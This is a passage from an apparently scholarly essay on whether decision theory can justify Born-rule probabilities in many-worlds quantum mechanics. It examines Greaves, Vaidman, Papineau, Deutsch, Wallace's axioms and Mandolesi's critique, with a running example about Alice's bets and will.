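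Saunders can answer that anticipating an experience is different from believing that it will occur, and that nobody can anticipate two incompatible experiences at once. On this view there is no fact about which result Alice will see, so she can know all the facts and still be unsure. Greaves thinks that uncertainty requires a fact that one doesn't know. An unmeasured electron typically has no exact position, so it is sensible to stop asking exactly where it is. Asking which result Alice's one successor will see is a similar mistake, because she will have more than one. Greaves also rejects calling Alice uncertain simply because both results matter to her decisions. That would make nearly every Everettian uncertain, but it assumes that they can use decision theory, which the uncertainty was supposed to justify.

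In 2008 Saunders and Wallace proposed that Alice, before the measurement, might not know which of two people she is. They borrowed the philosopher David Lewis's view that a person is a whole life, extended through time as a road is extended through space. Just as two roads can share a stretch before they separate, two people can share a single body until the measurement, when one will see "up" and the other "down". Peter Lewis and Paul Tappenden objected that Alice's word "I" can't pick out either person, because both are using the same mouth and having the same thought. Saunders and Wallace answered that one utterance can express two thoughts, one for each person.

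Lu sets aside the dispute about language and asks what fact Alice is supposed to be ignorant of. Before the measurement there is one body and one stream of thought. Whether we call the thought "which one am I?" the up-person's or the down-person's depends on which later stages we choose to group it with, so there is no hidden fact about whose thought it is. Lu then considers a repair in which two exactly similar minds are present from the start, only one of which will see "up". That would give Alice something to be ignorant of, but nothing physical would settle which mind goes with which result. Two physically identical universes could then differ in who becomes whom, which a physicalist can't accept. He finds the same fault in later versions in which whole worlds run side by side, exactly alike until the measurement.

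The physicist Lev Vaidman (2025), in *Probability of self-location in the framework of the many-worlds interpretation*, makes a related point about the roads. A driver on the shared stretch can wonder which road she will take because her car will follow only one, but when a photon goes both ways at a beam splitter, there is no single path for anyone to be uncertain about. Bohmian mechanics would supply one by adding particles to the quantum state. For an agent that believes the quantum state is all there is, I see no good way round this objection, and subjective uncertainty before the measurement seems to be the weakest of the available answers.

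This view would have helped the translation most. If Alice were uncertain about a branching act in the way a bettor is uncertain about a coin toss, all her old preferences over gambles would carry over, including those that came from enjoying or dreading suspense. Whether the view would cover her will depends on the version. A measurement made after Alice's death doesn't divide her life into two, so she can't wonder which of two people she is. But Saunders and Wallace also describe the ignorance as not knowing which world, from the big bang to the end of time, is ours. Worlds continue after Alice dies, so that version would cover her daughter's money.

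### Caring about every successor

Greaves herself argues that decision theory never needed the uncertainty. She starts from Derek Parfit's 1984 argument that what matters in survival is that there will be later people who resemble me and are causally connected to me in the right way. If caring about one's future was never more than this, Alice has the same reason to care about both successors as she previously had to care about one. Like a bettor, she has to consider several successors, but she does so because they will all be real, not because she doesn't know which one will be.

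The formalism then stays the same, and only its interpretation changes. Savage's acts now assign outcomes to branches instead of possible states, and the number that measured how likely a state was now measures how much Alice cares about her successor on that branch. She calls this a caring measure, and her bets reveal it just as bets reveal degrees of belief. Suppose Alice is just willing to pay 70p for a ticket that pays £1 on the "up" branch. Her "up" successor gains 30p and her "down" successor loses 70p. Over sums this small, she must care about the two successors in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3, because 0.7 × 30p and 0.3 × 70p are both 21p.

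Greaves proposes that a rational Everettian cares about successors in proportion to their weights. This removes the coherence problem, because a person can care about two people without being ignorant of anything. Greaves considers it a purely verbal question whether to call this measure of care "probability", and conjectures that it would also allow experiments to count as evidence.

The quantitative question is harder for her. One premise of the Deutsch–Wallace argument is that a rational agent doesn't mind how someone carries out a measurement if the state, the quantity measured and the payoffs are the same. She argues that this premise loses its intuitive support without uncertainty. She therefore accepts, as something close to a primitive principle, that a rational Everettian acts as if the Born rule were true. Someone who cares about both successors equally, whatever their weights,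 rejects this principle, but she has no independent proof that such a person is wrong.

The philosopher Huw Price raises a different difficulty. He argues that if branching replaces uncertainty, what there is to care about also changes, because Alice's successors are several real people and she might mind how unequally they fare.

Even if we accept the caring measure, an agent has more reason to keep some of its old preferences over gambles than others. Suppose Alice gave £40 a utility of 0.6 because the first £40 would pay off a debt and the rest would be a luxury. That reason still holds under branching, since a successor with £40 is more than halfway from the worst position to the best. But suppose each pound was worth the same to her, and she turned down B because she hated not knowing what would become of her. On Greaves's view Alice does know, so she no longer has that reason for choosing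 A. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives 0.6 in both cases, because the result depends only on which gambles she would take, not on why. An agent that adopts the caring measure therefore has to check the reasons for its old preferences before copying its utilities into the new model.

Parfit's argument concerns Alice's own successors, and she has none after her death. But her concern for her daughter never depended on expecting to become her. If she had reason to care about her daughter's one future, she has the same kind of reason to care about all her daughter's futures. Vaidman states the idea broadly enough to include these futures, writing in his paper in the 2024 collection that we care about all future parallel worlds according to their "measure of existence", his term for what weight measures. The caring measure can therefore cover the will if Alice divides her concern for other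 people by weight, as she divides her concern for herself. Parfit's account of survival does not support this further assumption.

### Not knowing where you are

Greaves does accept that Alice can be uncertain once the branching has happened. Suppose the device has given its result and Alice hasn't yet looked. She knows that there is a branch where it shows "up" and one where it shows "down", but she doesn't know which one she is on, which is called self-locating uncertainty. A passenger who wakes on a train with a perfect map of the line can be uncertain in the same way, since the map doesn't tell her which station she has reached.

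Vaidman has defended an account of this kind since 1998. In the version that Blackshaw and Franklin describe, Alice sets up an automatic experiment and falls asleep, and the result determines which of two identical rooms she wakes up in. Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll argued in 2018 that ordinary measurements also include a stage after the branching and before anyone looks at the result. They proposed that someone's credence in being one of several observers with identical experiences should not depend on the state of the surroundings, and claimed to derive the Born rule from a quantum form of this principle. Richard Dawid and Simon Friederich replied that the quantum form is not a special case of the general principle, so whatever plausibility the general principle has doesn't carry over to it. Vaidman and Adrian Kent object more basically that two observers in identical quantum states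 are one observer, who cannot be unsure which of the two she is.

Vaidman's 2025 paper develops that objection in reply to the philosopher David Albert, who asked his audience to imagine Captain Kirk of *Star Trek* stepping into a faulty transporter. Two Kirks will come out, one in blue and one in green, both with their eyes closed. Each can wonder which of them he is, and many philosophers think he can give a probability to being the one in blue. Albert then supposes that the outfit's colour records the result of a spin measurement. The chance of the result that blue records would then be the probability that "I" will turn out to be wearing blue.

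Vaidman tests the probability by asking what Kirk would pay for a ticket that pays a dollar if he is in blue. If a stranger who can see his outfit offers him the ticket for 50 cents, Kirk should refuse, because the stranger would make this offer only to the Kirk in green. But if Kirk can secretly choose which colour to bet on, 50 cents is a fair price. So with an ordinary faulty transporter, each Kirk has a probability of one half of being in blue, and this probability has a practical meaning.

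Vaidman thinks there is no such probability in Albert's quantum version, because there is only one Kirk. Until Kirk opens his eyes, everything his awareness depends on is in a single state in a single place, and only the outfit is in a superposition of blue and green. Vaidman says this holds even if the colour has already affected other parts of Kirk's brain. To fix this, he has the measurement also determine where Kirk lands, on the left in green or on the right in blue. Then there are two bodies in two places, someone nearby could tell them apart, and each Kirk can ask where he is.

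Albert's larger worry is that such probabilities are "irreducibly indexical". If a theory depends on them, experiments confirm it only for me, as a theory of the world centred on me, and Albert thinks science should aim for more than that. He sees no reason to accept this when there are workable mechanical solutions to the measurement problem. Vaidman grants that the probabilities are subjective and that no outsider, however powerful, could check them. But he points out that an agent on any branch has exactly the same experiences as an agent in a corresponding world where the state collapses, so he can't see how the first agent's evidence is any worse. He also thinks the alternatives are worse because they involve action at a distance and randomness. The comparison is now between whole interpretations, and Vaidman's answer will persuade only those who find action at a distance and randomness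 harder to accept than a science with first-person probabilities.

Timing is a more important problem for the money agent. Albert and Peter Lewis object that self-locating uncertainty comes too late, because Alice has to choose between A and B before the measurement, when she isn't uncertain about anything. She can't share her successors' uncertainty in advance either, because the question of which room she is in doesn't apply to her yet. Greaves examines a way to connect Alice's choice to that later uncertainty, using Wallace's principle that someone who rationally decides on a strategy for a later time, and learns nothing relevant in between, shouldn't change it when the time comes.

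Suppose Alice chooses B, sleeps through the measurement, and wakes in one of two identical rooms with a sealed envelope, which holds £100 in one room and nothing in the other. If her credences follow the weights, cautious Alice will swap her envelope for £40 in either room, because £40 has a utility of 0.6 for her and the envelope has an expected utility of 0.5. She knows before she goes to sleep that both her successors will want to exchange B for A, so she should choose A at the start.

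Greaves thinks this argument succeeds but hides the real reason, which is that Alice cares about both successors. The example supports Greaves. Once the envelopes are open, one successor will be glad that Alice chose B and the other will be sorry, so the argument works only if Alice defers to her successors before then, when they know least. In a single world she has a simple reason to defer, because she is as ignorant before the draw as they are. But in many worlds she isn't, and the best reason I can find is that the ignorant successors judge the act without favouring either branch, which looks much like caring about both of them.

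Most experiments also have no sleeping stage. Vaidman replies that covering the observer's eyes could hardly change the statistics, especially since such a change could allow faster-than-light signals. He thinks the rule that credence should follow weight needs its own postulate, although natural assumptions about locality and symmetry make it plausible.

Self-locating uncertainty justifies basing the translation on Alice's preferences about gambles that are already settled but not yet revealed, such as a bet on a coin hidden under someone's hand. Some people would rather bet on a coin before the toss than after it, and an agent like that would have to use its preferences about the hidden coin.

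The will shows the limits of the account. If the lawyer makes the measurement while Alice is alive and keeps the result secret, she may have successors who don't know which branch they are on, though on Vaidman's stricter view only if the result also puts them in different places. If the lawyer makes the measurement after her death, she has no successors who could be uncertain. Her daughter could be uncertain, but if Alice deferred to her daughter, she would be using her daughter's ranking of gambles instead of her own. It would be strange if the advice about the will depended on whether the measurement came before or after her death.

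### Stipulating that weights guide choice

The philosopher David Papineau thinks the critics are asking Everettians for something nobody else can provide. Blackshaw and Franklin report his argument that textbook quantum mechanics has its own probability problem, because it simply postulates collapse and the Born rule, whereas Everettians have at least tried to derive the rule. Every general account of probability has serious difficulties. Papineau also doubts that probability has to involve uncertainty at all, so he would reject the principle Lu calls Ignorance.

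Brown and Ben Porath (2020), in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, give some support to the claim that chance is already mysterious. Radioactive decay is a standard example of objective chance, but laboratories measure how often atoms decay. Brown and Ben Porath think philosophers widely assume that there is a chance behind these frequencies before explaining what it is. David Lewis held that, whatever chance is, it must satisfy his Principal Principle, which links what we know of the chances to how confident we should be. Wallace and Saunders claim that the Deutsch–Wallace theorem justifies this principle for many-worlds, but Brown and Ben Porath argue that it doesn't.

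A long series of bets shows why a justification is hard to find in either model. Suppose Alice buys a thousand tickets at 65p each, and each ticket pays £1 if a different electron, with weight 0.7 on "up", gives that result. She spends £650 and comes out ahead if she gets more than 650 "up" results. The chance of this is more than 99.9% in a single world, and in many worlds the branches where it happens have more than 99.9% of the weight. If she asks why she should be content to ignore the other outcomes, the single-world physicist can say only that they are very improbable, which relies on chance again, and the Everettian can say only that they have very little weight.

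If nobody has a deeper answer, the Everettian can stipulate that weights guide choice, as other physicists stipulate that chances do. Greaves and Wayne Myrvold said in 2010, in a passage that Jansson quotes, that taking the rule as basic leaves many-worlds "no worse off than any other theory vis-à-vis the philosophy of probability".

Blackshaw and Franklin doubt that this settles the matter. They think Everettians still have to show how an agent can coherently make probabilistic predictions when she knows that every result will occur and that some of her successors will see wildly unrepresentative ones. I agree, and I think Papineau's comparison works much better for the quantitative question than for the coherence question. In a single world, chance guides choice in two steps. It determines how confident Alice should be in each result, and her confidence then enters into the expected utility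 of each act. In many worlds she is already certain that each result will happen, so the weight cannot determine how confident she should be. Unless the Everettian can identify something for Alice to be uncertain about, the stipulation has to link weight directly to choice, which assumes more than the Principal Principle does.

Parity also allows the agent to follow the weights without requiring it to. An agent that judges each act by its worst branch doesn't accept the stipulation, and Papineau's comparison doesn't show that this is a mistake. He could fairly reply that the same is true of a person in a single world who ignores the chances.

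The agent can stipulate how its preferences translate. If it stipulates that weights take over the whole role of chances, agreement on gambles follows immediately, and even preferences like Allais's carry over unchanged. This also covers the will, because an event has a chance whether or not anyone lives to see it. But Alice would also keep a dislike of gambles that came entirely from not knowing the result, even though she now knows it. According to Jansson, Wallace accepts the stipulation as a fallback but believes that Everettians can do better and prove that a rational agent must follow the weights.

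## Deriving the weights: the Deutsch–Wallace argument

The Deutsch–Wallace argument began with the physicist David Deutsch's *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (1999). Deutsch considers a player who accepts quantum mechanics without the Born rule and does not know what "probability" means. He argues that if the player's preferences meet a few conditions, none of which mentions probability, the player will bet exactly as if the Born rule were true. Deutsch never says outright that he is assuming many-worlds, but Wallace (2002), in *Everettian Rationality*, and Saunders, in *Derivation of the Born Rule from Operational Assumptions*, read him that way.

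In what Deutsch calls a game, someone prepares a particle in a state that the player knows, measures it, and pays him an amount that depends on the result. The value of the game, V, is the guaranteed payoff he would accept instead of playing. Deutsch thinks every game must have such a value, because the player will either accept or refuse any price, and a rational player's answers have to fit a transitive ranking. If the state allows only one result, the player needs no notion of probability, and the game is worth whatever it pays. Deutsch has to derive the value of games like B from games of this kind.

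### Equal weights

Suppose B depends on an electron in the state

√½ |up⟩ + √½ |down⟩

and pays £100 for "up" and nothing for "down". Let B* be the same bet with the payoffs exchanged, so that it pays nothing for "up" and £100 for "down". For the moment, count each pound as one unit of utility. The derivation has three steps.

1. Reverse the signs. Let −B be the other side of the bet, where the player pays out £100 for "up" and nothing for "down". According to Deutsch's zero-sum rule, if money only changes hands between two players, the values of their positions add up to zero. So V(−B) = −V(B).
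2. Shift the payoffs. Add £100 for certain to −B. Deutsch assumes additivity, meaning that two payoffs received together are worth the sum of their separate values, so the addition raises the value to 100 − V(B). The new bet pays −100 + 100 = 0 for "up" and 0 + 100 = 100 for "down", which makes it B*. So V(B*) = 100 − V(B).
3. Swap the results. Exchanging "up" and "down" leaves the electron's state as it was, because the two amplitudes are equal. Deutsch takes it that the exchange makes no difference to the value either, so V(B*) = V(B).

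Then V(B) = 100 − V(B), and B is worth 50. For any two payoffs x₁ and x₂, the same steps with a shift of x₁ + x₂ give

V = (x₁ + x₂)/2

Deutsch calls this the pivotal result of the paper, and describes it as deriving a "tends to" from a "does".

The first two steps work for any amplitudes. If "up" has weight 0.7 and "down" has weight 0.3, they show only that V(B) and V(B*) add up to 100, so the values could be 70 and 30 or 60 and 40. Only the swap relies on the amplitudes being equal.

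The zero-sum rule is a stronger premise than it looks. Deutsch notes that it is trivially true when each game has a single payoff, then adopts it for games with several. An agent that judges an act by its worst branch values B at 0 and −B at −100, so it breaks the rule, although it accepts the shift and the swap. Wallace defends the rule with an argument he credits to Saunders. Suppose you pay exactly what a bet is worth to you, so you are indifferent to playing, and your opponent has the same preferences as you. If one of you stood to benefit, the other would stand to lose, so your opponent should be indifferent too. But two cautious people can both prefer not to bet against each other, which the argument assumes is impossible.

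The cautious agent, for whom £40 has a utility of 0.6, can't accept both of the first two steps for sums of money. If its utility rises in a straight line between £0 and £40, it values B and B* at about £33 each, or about £67 in total, but the two steps together require a total of £100. Deutsch knows that money satisfies additivity only approximately, and he restricts the argument to players whose payoffs can be given utilities that do add. But those utilities describe how sure payoffs combine. If a player's utilities of this kind are pounds, he has to value B at £50 and choose it over A. Deutsch's premises therefore determine the player's attitude to risk as well as the weights. Wallace calls these premises reasonable for small stakes, but points out that they would also require a player to risk his home for a one-in-a-million chance at a prize as large as Europe's yearly output.

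### Unequal weights

To handle more than two branches, Deutsch uses the principle of substitutability, which holds that replacing part of a game with something of equal value doesn't change the value of the whole game. Suppose two equally weighted results each lead to a further bet with two equally weighted results. The player can replace each further bet with the average of its payoffs, so the whole game is worth the average of all four payoffs. Repeating this step extends the result to eight branches, then sixteen, and so on.

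Three branches need a different method. Let v be the unknown value of a game that pays £35, £25 and £0 on three branches of weight 1/3 each. Now take a game with four branches of weight 1/4, which pay £35, £25, £0 and v. Its first three branches together amount to the three-branch game, which is worth v, and its last branch pays v. Since every part is worth v, the whole game is worth v. But a game with four equal branches is worth the average of its payoffs, so

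v = (35 + 25 + 0 + v)/4

and v = 20, which is the average of 35, 25 and 0. Deutsch works downwards in this way from each power of two to all the numbers below it.

Now suppose a bet pays £30 for "up", with weight 2/3, and nothing for "down", with weight 1/3. Whenever the result is "up", a second device measures another particle with two equally weighted results, which splits the "up" branch into two branches of weight 1/3. Deutsch attaches a side payment to this second measurement, say +£5 for one result and −£5 for the other, so that each branch has its own payoff. By the equal-weight result, the side payments are worth (5 − 5)/2 = 0, so under additivity and substitutability they don't change the value of the bet. The three branches now have equal weights and pay £35, £25 and £0, so the bet is worth (35 + 25 + 0)/3 = £20, which is 2/3 × £30. The same method covers every rational weight.

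A weight such as 1/√2, about 0.7071, cannot be written as a fraction. Saunders remarks that Deutsch took pains to avoid assuming continuity here, and Deutsch instead uses fractions arbitrarily close to 1/√2. If an act pays £30 on weight 1/√2 and nothing on the rest, then an act that pays £30 on weight 0.708 is at least as good, because it only moves some weight from £0 to £30. For the same reason, an act that pays £30 on weight 0.707 is no better. These two acts are worth £21.24 and £21.21, so the value of the original act lies between them, and closer fractions narrow the range to the single value £30/√2. This step relies on the premise that better payoffs never make a game worse, which Wallace calls Dominance in his reconstruction.

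Amplitudes can also be negative or complex. Deutsch notes that a physical process could change the phase (the sign, in the simplest case) after the measurement without affecting any payoff, so the player doesn't care whether it happens. For games with more than two payoffs, Deutsch builds the game out of two-payoff games by substitution. The general result is that a game is worth the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its weight. Deutsch adds that the player behaves as if the results were random only when he bets, and will say no if asked whether random processes occur.

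### The missing premise

The most influential criticism of the proof concerned the swap. In *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999) point out that Deutsch labels each state of the particle by its payoff. In that notation B and B* look identical, since both are an equal superposition of the state that pays 100 and the state that pays 0. If we write the particle's state and the payoffs separately, B and B* are different bets, and Deutsch needs a further premise to give them the same value.

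Barnum and colleagues show that the premise is missing by offering a rule that satisfies everything before it, namely that the result "up" always occurs. B is then worth 100 and B* is worth 0, which still add up to 100. They also ask why the swap should apply only to equal amplitudes, since at this stage amplitudes are just numbers attached to results. If it applied to unequal ones too, a game would be worth the plain average of its payoffs on all branches with nonzero weight. They compare the premise to Laplace's Principle of Insufficient Reason, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives that nobody has grounds to distinguish, and conclude that Deutsch had introduced probability through the notation.

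They also suspected that the plain-average rule met every condition Deutsch had stated, but they couldn't be sure because he had not defined substitutability precisely. The rule fails the version of substitutability that Wallace later wrote down. It values a bet that pays £30 on weight 2/3 and nothing otherwise at £15, the average of 30 and 0. Under substitutability, replacing the £30 with an even bet on £35 or £25 should not change this value, since the rule values the even bet at £30. But the resulting game has three branches, so the rule values it at £20.

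Wallace's reply to the main objection is that the missing premise follows from what a measurement is in many-worlds. Suppose a magnetic pulse turns "up" into "down" and "down" into "up", after which a device measures the electron and pays £100 if it shows "down". If we treat the pulse as part of the preparation, it leaves the symmetric state unchanged, so this is B*, the bet on that state that pays £100 for "down". If we treat the pulse as part of the measuring device, the larger device shows "down" exactly when an electron enters it "up", so this is B, the bet that pays £100 for "up". The same physical process is therefore both B and B*. Wallace uses the name Physicality for the premise that an agent must value two such bets equally. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the pulse changes the state, so the first description no longer matches B* and the argument rightly does not apply.

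Barnum and colleagues could not use this argument because they treated measurement as a basic part of the theory. In their picture, one specifies which quantity the device measures, and a rule then determines which result the state collapses to. That rule could be "the first result always occurs." Many-worlds has no collapse for such a rule to govern, and it treats the measuring device as a physical system like any other.

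Physicality concerns one process with two descriptions. Deutsch also needs the converse, that an agent should be indifferent between two different processes with the same description, meaning the same state, measured quantity and payoffs. Wallace calls this measurement neutrality and concedes that his notation, like Deutsch's, leaves it implicit. Measurement neutrality fails in Bohmian mechanics, where a particle always has a position. Even if the quantum state is symmetric, the particle is already on one side or the other, and an agent might reasonably prefer one process to another for that reason. Measurement neutrality also excludes the plain-average rule, which can value two such processes differently because one device might produce a trillion "up" branches where another produces one.

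Wallace defends measurement neutrality by arguing that measuring devices contribute to branching only by magnifying a superposition to everyday scale, and that they all do this equally. That defence relies on treating branching as subjectively uncertain, so that an agent expects to see one result or another. Greaves rejects this kind of uncertainty and thinks measurement neutrality loses its appeal without it. Wallace's reconstruction explicitly assumes that Everett's interpretation is true and that branching can legitimately be treated as uncertain, along with measurement neutrality and a fairly strong set of decision-theoretic axioms. It answers the charge that Deutsch's argument contains a faulty step, but it needs more premises than Deutsch's paper suggested.

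Barnum and colleagues had two other objections. The first was that ordinary decision theory already yields probabilities for anyone whose preferences are consistent, so Deutsch can't have derived probability from nothing. Wallace accepts this, and says that Deutsch derived the values of the probabilities. The second was that a theorem the mathematician Andrew Gleason proved in 1957 makes Deutsch's proof redundant. Gleason assumed that the probability of a result doesn't depend on which other results the same measurement could have given, and showed that, for any system with more than two distinguishable states, the probabilities must then follow the Born rule for some quantum state. Wallace replies that this doesn't explain why an agent should use probabilities for branching at all, or why the state in Gleason's formula must be the system's actual state. Both explanations need Deutsch's reasoning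 about bets.

Wallace also gives a shorter version of the proof, which shows how heavily the argument relies on additivity. Suppose one ticket pays £100 for "up" and another pays £100 for "down". Someone who holds both is certain to get £100. Additivity means that the price you would pay for a ticket doesn't depend on which tickets you already hold, so the two prices must add up to £100. Since the state is symmetric, each ticket is worth £50. A risk-averse agent would violate additivity by paying more for the second ticket than for the first, because the second removes the risk.

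### Wallace's axioms

Wallace's later proof does not assume additivity or the zero-sum rule, and derives indifference between measuring devices from other axioms. He published it as a chapter in 2010, and the online copy is Wallace (2018), *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*.

In this version, an act is everything that happens physically when the agent takes an option: the preparation, the measurement and the payment. A single transformation of the quantum state represents the act. A macrostate is a set of quantum states so alike that the agent doesn't care about the differences between them, and a branch is the part of the total state that lies in one macrostate. A reward is a larger set of states among which the agent has no preferences, such as all the states in which the agent has £100.

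Four axioms, which Wallace calls axioms of richness, describe the acts the agent can consider:

- **Reward availability.** Some act gives any chosen reward to all the agent's successors.
- **Branching availability.** Some act splits the agent's branch into any number of branches with any chosen weights.
- **Erasure.** If two states contain the same reward, there is an act for each of them such that both end in the same state, still with that reward.
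- **Problem continuity.** If an act is available, so are all acts close enough to it.

The other six are axioms of rationality and apply to the agent's preferences:

- **Ordering.** The agent can compare any two available acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- **Diachronic consistency.** If every successor after an act would prefer one continuation to another, or be indifferent, the agent must rank the two complete plans the same way beforehand.
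- **Microstate indifference.** The agent doesn't care which quantum state it is in within a macrostate. (The formal statement goes by the name "macrostate indifference".)
- **Branching indifference.** The agent doesn't mind a measurement that splits its branch without changing any successor's reward.
- **State supervenience.** The agent's preferences depend only on the physical states in which the acts leave its branch, so it can't prefer one route to a state over another route to the same state.
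- **Solution continuity.** If the agent prefers one act to another, tiny changes to either act don't reverse the preference.

Wallace defends most of the second list by appealing to what a physical agent can do. Decisions take time to carry out, and in many-worlds an agent branches trillions of times a second, so an agent at odds with its own later stages could not carry out a plan. No agent can distinguish acts with unlimited precision, so its preferences can't depend on such distinctions. He defends branching indifference on the ground that no agent could keep track of every split. Critics have mostly attacked branching indifference, state supervenience as a ban on caring about the overall pattern of branches, and diachronic consistency as a limit on attitudes to risk.

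Two deliberately odd rules show how the axioms exclude alternatives. The philosopher David Albert half-jokingly proposed that an agent should value each branch by its weight multiplied by the agent's mass there, because there is "more of him" on branches where he is fatter. Such an agent is indifferent to dieting in itself, but wants its successors to get fatter after good results and thinner after bad ones. The successors don't share this wish, so the rule violates diachronic consistency. The other rule maximizes expected utility using a quantum state other than the real one. It can give different values to two acts that produce the same physical state, which violates state supervenience.

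### Erasing the record

The central step of the proof replaces all three steps of Deutsch's equal-weight argument. Take B and B* on the symmetric electron again. After B, the total state is

√½ |record "up"⟩ |£100⟩ + √½ |record "down"⟩ |£0⟩

and after B* it is

√½ |record "up"⟩ |£0⟩ + √½ |record "down"⟩ |£100⟩

These are different physical states, because the £100 goes with a different record in each. Now let every successor destroy the record of the result and keep the money. Whichever bet the agent made, the state becomes

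√½ |blank 1⟩ |£100⟩ + √½ |blank 2⟩ |£0⟩

where "blank 1" and "blank 2" stand for whatever remains of the apparatus after a win and after a loss.

The Erasure axiom guarantees that acts destroying the record are available. By branching indifference, each successor is indifferent to destroying the record, because the successor's reward stays the same. (Wallace can't rely on microstate indifference here, since destroying a record might cause further branching.) By diachronic consistency, the original agent is therefore indifferent between B and B followed by erasure, and likewise for B*. The two erased bets end in the same physical state, so by state supervenience the agent is indifferent between them. Ordering makes indifference transitive, so the agent must rank B and B* equally.

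If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, erasure leaves £100 with weight 0.7 after B and with weight 0.3 after B*, so this chain of reasoning fails. The erasure is an idealization, because light that has already scattered off the device carries a trace of the result, and throwing the device away doesn't recover that light. Wallace answers that the agent lacks the fine control to know exactly which erasing act it is performing, so if any erasure is available, we should count them all as available.

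The argument handles unequal weights with one more operation, splitting a branch. Suppose bet C pays £100 on a branch of weight 2/3, and bet D pays £100 on two of the three equally weighted results of a measurement. After C, the successor with £100 can make a further measurement that splits its branch into two of weight 1/3, each still with £100. By branching indifference, the successor doesn't mind the split, so the original agent doesn't mind it either. The weights and rewards now match those of D, and erasing the records makes the two final states identical. The agent must therefore be indifferent between C and D.

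In Wallace's formal proof this works for any weights, so he doesn't need Deutsch's fractions. Suppose one act gives £100 on two branches of weights 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives it on branches of weights 0.4 and 0.1. Splitting each branch of the first act in the proportions of the second, 4 to 1, gives weights of 0.24, 0.06, 0.16 and 0.04. Splitting each branch of the second act in the proportions of the first, 3 to 2, gives 0.24, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.04. The two lists contain the same weights, so the branches can be paired off and their records erased. Wallace's general result, the Equivalence Lemma, is that if each reward has the same total weight under both acts, the agent must be indifferent between them.

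The Equivalence Lemma alone does not require the agent to care about branches in proportion to their weights. An agent that judges acts only by their worst branch also satisfies the lemma, since two acts with the same weight on every reward have the same worst reward. Diachronic consistency rules out that agent. Compare B with an act that gives £40 on weight 0.5 and nothing on the rest. The successors who receive money prefer £100 to £40 and the others are indifferent, so the agent must prefer B, but the worst-branch rule ranks the two acts equally.

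This argument requires that every branch with weight above zero matter to the agent. Wallace proves this in his Nullity Lemma. If the agent could ignore everything on a branch of some positive weight, it could also ignore a smaller branch of weight 1/N, for some whole number N. It could then ignore every branch of weight 1/N, by the Equivalence Lemma. Since an act can divide the whole future into N such branches, the agent would be indifferent to everything. Wallace uses the Nullity Lemma to derive his Dominance Lemma: of two acts that give only £100 or £0, the agent must prefer the one with more weight on £100.

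The last stage constructs utilities as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, but with weights instead of probabilities. Continuity ensures that some weight on £100 is exactly as good to the agent as £40 for certain, and for the cautious agent that weight is 0.6. Replacing £40 with that weight on £100 reduces any act over the three sums to a single weight on £100, just as gambles reduced to a single chance of £100. Diachronic consistency now justifies the replacement. Successors with £40 would be content to swap it for a measurement that pays £100 on weight 0.6 of their branch, so the original agent must also be content with that swap.

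### What the theorem fixes

Wallace's Born Rule Theorem applies to an agent whose available acts meet the richness axioms and whose preferences among those acts meet the rationality axioms. For any such agent, there is a utility function on rewards such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility, calculated with the branch weights. This function is unique up to positive affine transformations, that is, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

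The uniqueness claim applies to one preference ranking at a time. Wallace describes the Born rule as "the unique rational strategy available", which people easily misread as meaning that all rational Everettians must value branching acts alike, or that the theorem determines whether to choose A or B. Given the cautious agent's complete ranking of acts, the utilities of £0, £40 and £100 must be 0, 0.6 and 1, or a rescaled version such as 10, 40 and 60. Given the bolder agent's ranking, they must be 0, 0.4 and 1. Both agents satisfy every axiom, though they disagree about A and B. They must use the same branch weights. A third agent who treated a branch of weight 0.5 as though it counted for 0.9 would violate at least one axiom.

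So an agent that ranked only the three sums of money before accepting many-worlds still can't choose between A and B. But the theorem leaves it only one number to decide, the weight on £100 at which it would give up a sure £40. That number fixes its preferences among all branching acts over the three sums. Deutsch's version seems to settle more only because additivity fixes the number in advance for any agent that values sure payoffs in proportion to their size in pounds.

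The theorem doesn't establish agreement on gambles either. All ten axioms concern only the agent's preferences after it has accepted many-worlds. An agent that gave £40 a utility of 0.6 in its old model could adopt 0.4 in the new one without violating any axiom. Ruling this out requires a separate principle that learning the truth about physics is no reason for the agent to change how it trades one reward against another. An agent whose old ranking followed Allais's pattern would have to give up either that ranking or one of the axioms, since no utility function represents the pattern.

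### Mandolesi's check of the proof

The mathematician André Mandolesi went through the formal argument line by line in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2017). He says earlier critics had attacked the ideas behind the axioms without examining the proof itself in detail. He rearranges the proof, supplies missing conditions and suggests corrections. Some repairs are small. For example, the proof of the Equivalence Lemma might require splitting a branch into parts, one of which has zero weight, but the branching axiom allows only positive weights.

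The most serious gap is in the Nullity Lemma. Wallace assumes that if an agent doesn't care what happens on one set of branches, and doesn't care what happens on another, then it doesn't care what happens on the two sets together. In classical decision theory this is easy to prove by changing what happens on the first set while leaving the second alone, and then changing the second. But in quantum mechanics a physical transformation has to keep distinct branches distinct, so combining one act's treatment of the first set with another act's treatment of the second may not give a possible transformation, and the axioms don't guarantee that it does.

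Mandolesi proposes to define a negligible set of branches as one with zero weight. The rest of the proof then works if readers accept diachronic consistency with the new definition, which he considers just as plausible. But Wallace meant to prove that a rational agent can't ignore a branch just because its weight is small. The new definition makes that claim an assumption, as part of diachronic consistency.

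Mandolesi also finds that the proof doesn't need macrostate indifference, either as Wallace explains it informally, in terms of states the agent can't tell apart, or in the much stronger form of the formal axiom. He does add an axiom that the agent strictly prefers at least one act to another. Without it, an agent could be indifferent to everything, and its choices would satisfy Wallace's theorem but fit any other set of weights equally well.

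Mandolesi's most important finding is that diachronic consistency, which Wallace presents as a ban on conflict between an agent and its successors over time, combines two conditions. The first is that a preference doesn't change merely because the agent has carried out the first stage of a plan, which already follows from state supervenience. The second is that if two acts agree on some branches, the agent's preference between them depends only on the branches where they differ. This is a branching version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom, which Allais's examples put in doubt. Only the second condition adds anything to the other axioms. It concerns how the agent combines its interests across branches, so Wallace's remarks about planning over time don't obviously support it. Mandolesi calls all six "preference axioms" and leaves to another paper whether rationality requires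 them.

### Weights and the Principal Principle

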